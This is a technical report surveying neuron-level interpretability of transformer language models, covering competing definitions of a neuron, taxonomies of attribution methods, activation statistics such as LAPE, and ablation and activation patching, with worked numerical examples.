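# Neuron-level analysis of language models by activation, gradient and change in prediction probability

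## What is a neuron, and how are the methods for studying one classified?

Neuron-level analysis is a branch of interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers look for the single units that matter to a language model's prediction and try to establish what each contributes. Llama-7B, one of two models examined in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2023), has about 352,000 candidate units, 11,008 in each of its 32 layers. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) surveys the early work and lists practical uses for it, including controlling bias by acting on the relevant neurons and shrinking a model by removing the least useful ones. This literature is hard to read because researchers mean different things by "neuron" and sort their methods into overlapping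 categories.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It begins by looking up a vector for each token, a list of $d$ numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-7B). A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer holds an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that is already there:

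$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) organise their whole account of the architecture around it, because a sum lets them ask what each part added. Real models also rescale the vector before each block, but surveys usually omit that step from their formulas, as do the formulas here.

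The feed-forward block consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

The up projection $W_{\text{up}}$ has $N$ rows. Multiplying row $k_i$ by the incoming vector gives one number, which is large when the vector points in the direction of $k_i$. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each of the $N$ numbers by itself; ReLU, a simple choice, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. What comes out is the activation $a_i$. The down projection $W_{\text{down}}$ has $N$ columns, and multiplying the matrices out column by column gives the identity on which most neuron-level work rests:

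$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, the neuron's output vector. Training fixes it, so it is the same for every input, and only its multiplier $a_i$ changes from token to token. (Papers that write vectors as rows, as Ferrando and colleagues do, find the output vectors in the rows of the matrix.)

Many recent models use a gated version called SwiGLU, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, point out. A third matrix supplies a gate vector $g_i$ for each neuron, and the activation becomes a product:

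$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The layer's output is still a sum of activations times output vectors. But the second factor in a gated neuron's activation can have either sign, so the activation can be large and negative, which pushes the residual stream along $-v_i$. So "the neuron fired" could refer to either the gate or the product.

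After the last layer the model multiplies the residual stream by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. The resulting scores are the logits $z_w$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_t e^{z_t}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives the first token a probability of 0.03. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the four logits raises that probability to 0.20. Adding 6, 4, 4 and 4 instead raises every logit by 3 more but gives the same distribution. Many studies therefore measure a logit difference, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", rather than a single logit.

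### Competing definitions of a neuron

Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that comes directly out of an element-wise nonlinearity, so the neuron is the number $a_i$. They call the coordinates of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". Yu and Ananiadou call the output vector $v_i$ the neuron and treat $a_i$ as its coefficient. They also count each column of an attention head's output matrix as a neuron. Zhang and colleagues define a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, $k_i$ and $v_i$, with $a_i$ as its state on a given input.

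In an ungated layer, these three definitions identify the same $N$ neurons, so a list of neuron numbers compiled under one definition can be used under another. Statements about a neuron's properties are harder to transfer. For example, "a large neuron" could mean one with a large activation, which can be zero on one token and large on the next, or one with a large output vector, which is the same for every token.

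Sajjad and colleagues use "neuron" far more broadly, for any single dimension of a component's output. By this definition, a layer of BERT-base, a widely studied language model from 2018, has 768 neurons, and each of its attention heads has 64. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) likewise count any single coordinate of an internal vector as a neuron, but they acknowledge that this groups together neurons from different places in the model, which often encode different types of features.

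Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) give a fifth definition in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, which covers models that handle images as well as text. They define a neuron as "an element $m_j$ of a layer's parameter $M$", which they describe as the most widely used definition, and mention the hidden activation and the output dimension as alternatives. None of the other surveys named here uses this definition. The single index suggests that $m_j$ is a whole row of the matrix, which would be the incoming weights $k_i$, but read literally, an element would be one of the 4,096 numbers in that row.

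The definition of a neuron affects what an analyst finds. Suppose a layer has two hidden neurons, both with activation 5, and their output vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0.2)$. The layer's output is $(0, 1)$. An analyst who treats output dimensions as neurons will record the first one as inactive, even though two strongly active hidden neurons are cancelling each other there and setting either to zero would shift that dimension by 5. If neurons are defined by their weights, changing one affects every position of every text, while a researcher who changes an activation can confine the change to one token.

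Defining a neuron also means choosing a coordinate system, and some coordinate systems are more likely than others to contain meaningful units. A basis is privileged when the architecture makes features more likely to align with its individual coordinates. The element-wise nonlinearity does this for hidden activations because it acts on each coordinate separately. Without such an operation, one could rotate the vector and undo the rotation in the next matrix, leaving the model's output unchanged, so no coordinate would have a special status.

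Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" and not "is", in four sentence patterns of varying difficulty. They scored every unit with integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, on 300 sentence pairs per pattern. They then kept the highest-scoring units, replaced all the others with their average values, and checked on 40 further pairs how much of the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verbs remained. The set they had to keep was about 100 times smaller when the units were hidden activations than when they were dimensions of the layer's output.

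Earlier comparisons between neurons and the learned features of sparse autoencoders used those output dimensions as the "neurons". Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of many rarely active features. Neurons' reputation as poor units of analysis therefore came partly from how they were defined. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. Their main test covers only one grammatical behaviour in templated sentences, though they report supporting results on two Gemma 2 models. They also count the same hidden unit at two token positions as two nodes, so a circuit of 200 nodes may contain fewer than 200 distinct units.

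Even in a privileged basis, a neuron may not have a single meaning. Mueller and colleagues stress that many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. They give the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers.

In this report, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer, read after the nonlinearity and any gate but before the down projection, unless a study defines it otherwise.

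### Three ways of sorting the methods

Lin and colleagues divide neuron-level methods into two main categories. Gradient-based attribution uses gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each neuron, to work out how neuron values influence the model's predictions. Activation-based analysis detects whether a neuron is active on a given input. Researchers have used it to find neurons specialised for particular tasks or languages, as well as "dead" neurons that never activate. This division is common, and *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts earlier work in nearly the same way, into gradient-based attribution and methods that use the probability of activation.

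The same section of the multimodal survey describes three more groups of methods. "Prediction probability changes" covers methods that change a neuron's value and observe the final prediction. "Attribution method" refers to projecting an internal vector into the output space, and is easily confused with the gradient-based attribution described a few paragraphs earlier. "Other" covers the remaining methods, including work that follows a neuron's influence through later attention heads.

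Yu and Ananiadou's method is the survey's main example under probability changes, but it does not fit the description of that category. Their score, the log-probability increase, is computed at the neuron's own layer. They multiply the residual stream by the unembedding matrix once without the neuron's contribution $a_i v_i$ and once with it, and measure how much the log probability of the target token rises. The later layers never process the altered vector. Yu and Ananiadou call the method "static" and rerun the model only afterwards, to test the ten highest-scoring neurons by setting their parameters to zero. The score is a change in probability, but it comes from a projection into output space, which the survey lists under a separate heading.

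Sajjad and colleagues had drawn up five classes four years earlier:

- visualisation, in which a person looks at a neuron's activations over sentences and guesses at its role;
- corpus-based methods, which collect statistics on when a neuron is active;
- probing-based methods, which train a simple classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the activations and treat its weights as importance scores;
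- causation-based methods, which tie neurons to the model's prediction;
- miscellaneous methods, such as clustering similar neurons or generating text that maximises an activation.

Three of the five classes of methods concern activations. Projection onto the vocabulary has no class of its own. The causation-based class contains ablation, which means changing a neuron and observing the effect, and an application of integrated gradients to factual knowledge in BERT.

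Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide methods for locating the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour into six categories: magnitude analysis, causal attribution, gradient detection, probing, vocabulary projection and circuit discovery. Their scheme separates changing a neuron from differentiating with respect to it, and gives projection its own category. Circuit discovery overlaps with causal attribution and gradient detection, because it uses interventions and gradient scores to find connected pathways of components.

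| Question about the neuron | Lin and colleagues | Sajjad and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it fire? | activation-based analysis | visualisation, corpus-based, probing-based | magnitude analysis, probing |
| What happens if it is changed? | prediction probability changes | causation-based (ablation) | causal attribution |
| How sensitive is the output to it? | gradient-based attribution | causation-based (knowledge attribution) | gradient detection |
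| What does it write? | "attribution method" | no class | vocabulary projection |

### Local or global, correlational or causal

Methods can also be classified as local, if they interpret a neuron's role in one example, or global, if they gather statistics over many examples. Sajjad and colleagues mark corpus-based and probing methods as global, knowledge attribution as local and ablation as either. The label depends a good deal on how someone uses the method. Arora and colleagues, for instance, compute a gradient score for each sentence pair and average over the data set, which turns a series of local measurements into a ranking for the whole task. Such an average can hide a neuron that matters a great deal in only a few sentences.

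The second distinction is between correlational and causal evidence. A correlational method finds that a neuron's activation goes together with something, such as French text or plural subjects. A causal method, in Mueller and colleagues' usage, intervenes. It sets the neuron to a value it would not otherwise have had and compares some output measure $m$ before and after:

$$m(x) - m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a_i = \tilde{a})\big)$$

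The notation "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes on the neuron. Mueller and colleagues call the result an indirect effect because they regard the neuron as a stage between input and output, while Ferrando and colleagues call it a total effect because they regard the neuron itself as the cause.

The surveys disagree about gradient methods, largely because they use different criteria for what counts as causal. Sajjad and colleagues classify integrated gradients as causal, alongside ablation. They ask whether an interpretation is connected with the model's prediction, and a gradient plainly is. Mueller and colleagues require an intervention with an observed outcome. They treat gradient-based methods only as local approximations, since these do not directly establish that the output would have differed had the neuron differed. Integrated gradients falls between these criteria because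 it runs the model with neurons set to intermediate values, but records the gradients there and not the resulting predictions. The stricter criterion is more useful for judging evidence, because a gradient can be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, and only an intervention will reveal the error.

### The four questions

Activation methods examine when a neuron fires, using activations $a_i$ collected over many texts. They need not use the model's prediction. Activation alone does not establish a neuron's importance, although *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, equates high activation with higher impact on later layers and the output, and low or zero activation with a disabled neuron. In the sum $\sum_i a_i v_i$, a large activation may multiply an output vector $v_i$ that has no bearing on the token in question. In a gated layer, a strongly negative activation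 is low, but the neuron is still active. Zhang and colleagues add that a later layer may cancel what a highly active component contributes.

To measure how a neuron affects the prediction, the researcher replaces its activation $a_i$ with another value, runs the rest of the model again and compares the predictions. This captures the neuron's effect through every route to the output, but the result can differ depending on whether the replacement is zero, an average or the activation from a different sentence. Testing neurons one at a time also takes a separate run for each.

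*How sensitive is the output to it?* One backward pass through the model yields the gradient $\partial m / \partial a_i$ for all neurons at once. Multiplying it by the size of a proposed change gives an estimate of what an intervention would do,

$$m(x) - m\big(x \mid \text{do}(a_i = \tilde{a})\big) \approx (a_i - \tilde{a})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

which is reliable for small changes and less so where the model's response is strongly curved.

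Some methods measure a neuron's direct effect on the output logits. The product $W_U v_i$ shows which tokens' logits the neuron's output vector raises or lowers, and computing it requires no input text. Multiplying this product by the neuron's activation gives its direct contribution to the logits on a particular input, apart from the final rescaling step. This measure can miss the importance of a neuron that acts mainly by influencing later layers.

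## What can be learned from when a neuron fires?

Activation-based methods start by running the model over a large collection of texts and recording every neuron's activation on every token. This requires only forward passes, the ordinary computation that turns an input into a prediction, and one pass over the corpus covers all the neurons. For the 352,000 neurons of LLaMA-2 7B, 100 million tokens would produce about 35 trillion numbers, so researchers keep only a short summary for each neuron, such as the examples that activated it most strongly or a count of how often it fired. What they can learn depends on which summary they keep.

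### The strongest examples

One option is to keep, say, the 20 highest activations of each neuron with the surrounding text. Someone then reads these top-activating examples and looks for what they have in common. If nearly all are clauses from contracts, the natural guess is that the neuron detects legal language.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied this approach to CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. They studied the last convolutional layer on the image side, where a "neuron" is one channel of an image-processing network, not a unit in a transformer's feed-forward layer. For each neuron, they looked at the images that activated it most, the English words that activated it most when shown as pictures, and synthetic images optimised to increase its activation. They then classified a sample of 50 neurons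 by hand, judging 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic but with interpretable facets. They could not interpret the remaining 6%.

The neurons that attracted most attention were multimodal. One fires for a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. An older image network that Goh and colleagues used for comparison had a neuron for human faces that barely reacted to drawings of faces or to text. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the work, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, yet the team never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that the information lies in a pattern across many neurons, which a neuron-by-neuron catalogue would miss.

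*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reported that multimodal neurons can appear even when the transformer itself has been trained only on text. It also reported that changing these neurons' activations could remove concepts from the model's image captions. Top-activating examples could not have revealed this effect, because they show which inputs activate a neuron but not how the network uses that activation.

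Top examples also show only a neuron's strongest activations. To see the rest of one neuron's range, Goh and colleagues hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero related to Donald Trump. At lower activations, the neuron responded to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. Rainbow flags and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. pushed it at least four standard deviations below zero. A list of top examples would have led to the label "Donald Trump" and missed both the associates and the negative responses. Goh and colleagues add in their paper's contributions note that neurons sometimes behave quite differently at medium and strong activations. Sampling the whole range would reveal such differences, but hand-labelling hundreds of examples for each of 352,000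 neurons isn't feasible.

### Overlap with labelled concepts

A person reading examples can see a pattern where there is none. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the reader with a score. They assembled Broden, a set of images in which people had marked objects, parts, materials and other concepts, in most cases pixel by pixel. For each channel $k$ of an image network, they found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. They then compared this region with the area $L_c(x)$ that carries the label $c$, using intersection over union:

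$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the channel's regions cover 100 pixels in total, the labelled areas cover 200 and 60 pixels belong to both, the score is 60/240, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept when the score exceeded 0.04. This cutoff is less lenient than it sounds, because the channel's activation threshold makes high scores hard to reach. If a channel is above its activation threshold on 0.5% of the image area and the concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1 even when every highlighted pixel lies inside the labelled area.

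The automatic labels were good, but not as good as labels written by people. Raters saw 15 images with the channel's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The automatic labels did worse there partly because Broden had too few concepts for low-level colours and textures. A channel that consistently detects something absent from Broden still gets a low score.

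Bau and colleagues also used the score to test whether single channels are worth studying. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the channels but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching channel fell by 80%. This is early evidence from a vision model for the privileged basis that Arora and colleagues later examined in language models.

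The method is limited because it needs labelled images. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) describes CLIP-Dissect, a successor that needs no labelled data because it uses a multimodal model to match neurons with concept words. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that a high overlap doesn't show whether removing the channel would affect how the network handles that concept, an objection that also applies to CLIP-Dissect.

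### How often a neuron fires

Counting how often a neuron fires requires no labels and no person to read the text that activates it. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron fired in the OPT language models, which have from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive. They loaded one layer at a time, so a single graphics processor was enough even for the largest model.

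When Voita and colleagues ran language models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, code, mathematics, legal texts and other material, many neurons never fired. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. All of this sparsity was in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues concede that a dead neuron may respond to a pattern too rare to have come up. If tokens were independent draws, we could be 95% confident that a neuron that never fired on 20 million of them has a true firing rate below about one in 6.7 million. But tokens cluster by topic, so a neuron that responds to Tibetan place names could stay silent through any amount of English case law.

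Some of the living neurons in the early layers were what Voita and colleagues call token detectors. Each detector responds to a group of one to five tokens. It fires at least 95% of the time when one of these tokens is present, and the tokens account for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most covered variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The detectors in each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below had not, so although no layer covered more than about 1,500 tokens, together they covered more than 10,000. Voita and colleagues also found similar detectors for sequences of two and three tokens.

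Other neurons fired according to position in the text, regardless of the words. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons together covered all 2,048 positions, each firing at different ones. Someone reading the top examples for one of these neurons would find unrelated snippets and might well conclude that the neuron was uninterpretable. The pattern appears only when firing is tabulated against position.

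These findings depend on the model's design. Even within the OPT family, the 350-million-parameter model had no dead neurons, which Voita and colleagues link to its placing the normalisation step after each block rather than before. The definition of "dead" also relies on ReLU producing exact zeros. In models with smooth or gated activations, a neuron's value is almost never exactly zero, so counting firings requires choosing a threshold.

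### Comparing firing rates across languages

A firing rate becomes more informative when researchers compare it across kinds of text. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, wanted to find neurons that serve a single language, and introduced language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. For neuron $i$ and language $k$, let $p_i^k$ be the share of tokens in that language on which the neuron fires. Dividing each rate by the sum over all $l$ languages turns the rates into proportions that add up to one, and LAPE is the entropy of these proportions:

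$$\tilde p_i^{\,k} = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_{m=1}^{l} p_i^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_i = -\sum_{k=1}^{l} \tilde p_i^{\,k} \ln \tilde p_i^{\,k}$$

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the total and highest when all languages have equal shares. The table shows the entropy calculation for three invented neurons and three languages.

| Firing rates | Proportions | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |
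| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 0.006, 0.0003, 0.0003 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.37 |

For the neuron in the top row, the first language contributes $-0.909 \ln 0.909 = 0.087$ and each of the others contributes $-0.045 \ln 0.045 = 0.141$, for a total of 0.37. The neuron in the bottom row has the same LAPE, although it fires on only six tokens in a thousand even in the language where it fires most, because dividing by the sum removes the overall firing rate. Selecting neurons by low entropy alone would therefore include many that hardly ever fire.

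Tang and colleagues added a minimum-activity filter for this reason. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE and required a firing rate above the 95th percentile of all rates in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B this cut-off was 0.515. The filter would keep the neuron in the top row and remove the one in the bottom row. However, it would also remove a neuron that fires on 30% of French tokens and never on anything else, even though that neuron has an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

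From 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of seven languages, the method selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. French had 6,082 and Chinese 5,153, but English had only 836. Tang and colleagues speculate that the model needs fewer specialized neurons for English because English dominates its training data. Another possible explanation is that the model processes other languages partly with neurons it learned to use for English. Those neurons would fire for every language, so LAPE's scoring rule would exclude them. Switching off the neurons selected for one language in LLaMA-2 mainly harmed performance in that language.

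Later studies have not fully reproduced these results. Tang and colleagues found language neurons concentrated in the lowest and highest layers, with about 7,000 in the second layer and only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B. In that model, most language neurons were in layers 17 to 28, with little concentration in the early layers. The two studies used different models, languages and corpora, any of which could explain the disagreement.

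The entropy depends on which languages the researcher includes. Take a neuron that fires on 60% of Spanish tokens, 60% of Portuguese tokens and 3% of English tokens. In a study of Spanish and English, its LAPE is 0.19, so the neuron looks highly specific. Adding Portuguese raises the LAPE to 0.79. Every activation-based method similarly assumes that the sampled corpus represents the inputs of interest, but with LAPE the choice of languages is part of the score's calculation.

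A language neuron may also be responding to the writing system. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their neurons, which they attribute to shared characters. In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found more specialised neurons for Chinese, Hindi and Tibetan than for languages in the Latin alphabet, and little overlap between the two groups. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which selects its units with LAPE, mainly argues that script takes priority. Entropy cannot separate language from script when the two always occur together in the corpus.

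The threshold for "firing" causes more trouble. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when the output of its activation function is above zero, which is a natural boundary for ReLU but mostly a convention for smooth and gated functions. In a gated layer they apply this test to the gate, $\text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)$, and ignore the other factor, $k_i \cdot x$. *On the Limitations of Language Targeted Pruning* (2024), which applies LAPE to Llama-3, describes this as a simplification, and it can badly misclassify neurons. If $g_i \cdot x = 0.01$ and $k_i \cdot x = 0.1$, the activation is only about 0.0005, but the neuron counts as active. If $g_i \cdot x = -1.28$ and $k_i \cdot x = 10$, the activation is about $-2.8$, and the neuron counts as inactive despite having a far larger effect on the residual stream.

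The other cut-offs are also conventions. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that LAPE is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". The study's minimum firing rates were 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. The cut-offs largely determine how many neurons a study reports, so differences between studies' counts mean little unless the cut-offs match.

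### Automatic descriptions

LAPE and Network Dissection can only find categories that a researcher has thought of in advance. Reading a neuron's top examples avoids this limit but takes too long for a whole model, so researchers have used language models to do the reading. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces the approach to Bills and colleagues, who used GPT-4 in 2023 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 received text samples that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation of what the samples had in common.

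Bills and colleagues scored each explanation by having a second language model predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage, given only the explanation and the text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons reached 0.8. They also note that the second model is itself opaque, so a high score may partly reflect its ability to guess patterns.

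The correlation score drops only slightly when an explanation misses a neuron's weak activations. Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.97, although the explanation misses the weaker response. Explanations drawn from top examples are likely to miss weaker responses in this way.

In a simpler test, a model acts as a judge and predicts only whether the neuron will be active. In detection scoring, the judge reads the explanation and decides whether a new sentence activates the neuron. In fuzzing, it decides whether highlighted words within the sentence do. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues used both tests on sparse autoencoder features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025). Median accuracy was 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing,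 where guessing gives 0.5. Average precision was 0.85 and average recall was 0.64, so the judge was usually right when it predicted activity but missed about a third of the active cases.

An explanation can get a passable score and still miss what sets a feature apart. Andrylie and colleagues had selected these features because each was active in a single language. They print explanations for two English features, one about conversational fragments and the other about structural elements of formal writing such as dates and conjunctions. Neither explanation mentions English. The explaining model worked from activating examples, and if all of those are in English, they don't show that the language matters. Adding contrasting examples on which the feature is inactive would help. Feldhus and Kopf also list output-based tests, in which researchers intervene on a unit and check whether the model's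 behaviour changes as the description predicts.

### Neurons with several meanings

Polysemantic neurons are difficult for all of these methods. Feldhus and Kopf attribute them to superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by encoding each concept as a combination of many activations. Each neuron therefore helps encode many concepts.

Summaries of when a neuron fires can hide some of what it responds to. Suppose a neuron reaches 10 on legal clauses and 4 on baseball reports, and baseball is ten times as common in the corpus. All of its top examples will be legal, while its firing rate will mostly reflect baseball. Network Dissection has the same problem with images because it keeps only the best-matching label for each channel, even when several pass the threshold. LAPE can miss such a neuron entirely. If a neuron fires on most French words and also on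 numerals in every language, its rates might be 0.60 for French and 0.20 for each of two other languages. That gives an entropy of 0.95, which is too close to the maximum of 1.10 for LAPE to select it.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic is not always clear. CLIP's finance neuron responds to piggy banks and to strings of dollar signs, which look nothing alike but share an obvious theme. Goh and colleagues also describe a morning neuron that fires for pictures of breakfast. Whether such a neuron has one broad meaning or two narrow ones depends on how broad a theme the reader will accept, and a language model writing descriptions can always produce one broad enough to cover everything. Feldhus and Kopf report that Bills and colleagues had already noticed that such explanations tend to be too broad.

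Most methods for describing neurons still give each neuron one description. Andrylie and colleagues instead computed LAPE on sparse-autoencoder features, which tend to have a single meaning. They adjusted the filters for these features. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and its firing rate in every other language had to be below half its highest rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features qualified. Most were in the middle and late layers, a distribution similar to that of the model's language-specific neurons.

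## What happens to the prediction when a neuron is changed?

Researchers change a neuron's activation and rerun the model to find out whether the model would have predicted something else without that neuron, which a record of when the neuron fires cannot show. Zhang and colleagues describe such interventions as the gold standard for finding which parts of a model cause a behaviour.

### Running the model twice

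Suppose a researcher gives the model the input "The parents near the car" and measures the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". They first run the model normally and record the logit difference, say 3.0. The second run is identical up to the neuron's layer, where the researcher's code overwrites the activation $a_i$ with a chosen value $\tilde{a}$. The remaining layers then process the altered residual stream. If the logit difference is now 2.2, replacing the activation has reduced it by 0.8.

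Overwriting the activation changes the layer's output by $(\tilde{a} - a_i)\,v_i$. The effect on the prediction then depends on how the later layers respond. The researcher must also choose where in the text to intervene. Changing the activation only at the last token tests what the neuron does there, while changing it at every token also captures anything the neuron adds at "parents" that attention later carries to the last token.

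### Choosing the replacement value

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, which removes the neuron's output vector from the layer's sum. The result can be misleading when a neuron has about the same activation on every token. Such a neuron adds a nearly constant vector, which later layers have adapted to during training. Removing it may make the model's predictions much worse even though the neuron carries little information about the input.

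Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation with its average over a set of texts. This keeps the constant part of the activation and removes only what is particular to the current input. Resample ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's activation on another input, usually one drawn at random.

These choices can give very different results for the same neuron. Suppose its activation is 3.0 on the sentence being studied, each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the logit difference, and later layers do not react to the change.

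| Replacement | Value | Fall in logit difference | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.20 | What if the neuron wrote nothing? |
| Mean | 2.8 | 0.08 | What if its activation were merely typical? |
| Another sentence | 0.5 | 1.00 | What if it fired as it does on that sentence? |

An importance score therefore means little unless the study also reports the replacement value.

Interventions can also push the model into states that never occur in normal use. Ferrando and colleagues raise this concern about zero ablation and about replacement values taken from runs on noisy inputs. A large effect may then show only that the model malfunctions on unusual activations. Zero ablation is less of a concern for a ReLU neuron, whose activation may be zero on most tokens. The mean can be a less natural replacement. If a neuron's activation is 0 on 90% of tokens and 10 on the rest, its mean is 1,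 a value it never takes. A resampled value is one the neuron does produce, but the other neurons keep their values from the original sentence, and that combination may never occur.

### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a chosen contrasting input, which differs from the original in fewer ways than a randomly chosen text would. To study grammatical number, a researcher might contrast "The parents" with "The parent". A neuron that detects that a verb is due will have nearly the same activation on both, so patching it will have almost no effect on the prediction. Zero ablation might rank the same neuron highly, because the model needs it to produce any verb.

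*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations. It also advises trying several contrasting prompts, since each gives different information. However, Ferrando and colleagues note that patching requires someone to design the prompt templates and their counterparts for every task.

Researchers can patch in either direction. Noising inserts a value from the contrasting run into the original run to test whether the original value was necessary for the prediction. Denoising inserts the original value into the contrasting run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the prediction. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a later neuron fires if either neuron A or neuron B signals a plural subject. Noising A changes nothing, because B still signals the plural, but denoising A restores the plural verb. If the later neuron fires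 only when both A and B signal a plural subject, noising A destroys the prediction, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it. A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss A's role in one of these cases.

Causal tracing (Meng et al., 2022) is a well-known use of denoising. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which makes the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". The researcher then copies internal states from a clean run into the noisy one, one location at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability each one restores. Feed-forward blocks in early layers restored it at the subject's tokens, and attention blocks in later layers did so at the final token. Because these experiments intervened on whole blocks, they narrowed the search to certain layers and positions but did not identify single neurons.

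### Choosing what to measure

The size of an effect also depends on how the researcher measures the prediction. Suppose that only "are" and "is" have any appreciable probability. The probability of "are" then depends on the logit difference $D$ alone:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

If a neuron adds 1 to $D$, removing it lowers the probability from 0.500 to 0.269 when $D$ was 0, but only from 0.993 to 0.982 when $D$ was 5. The neuron has the same effect on the logits in both cases, but the drop in probability is about 20 times smaller in the second.

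| $D$ before and after | Probability before and after | Fall in probability | Fall in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −6 | 0.0067, 0.0025 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| 0, −1 | 0.500, 0.269 | 0.231 | 0.620 |
| 5, 4 | 0.993, 0.982 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Probability exaggerates effects when the target token's probability is near 0.5 and shrinks them elsewhere. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore advises including at least one continuous measure that is roughly linear in the logits, such as logit difference or log probability. As the table shows, log probability is roughly linear only while the target token is unlikely. When the target's probability is close to 1, log probability is as insensitive as probability.

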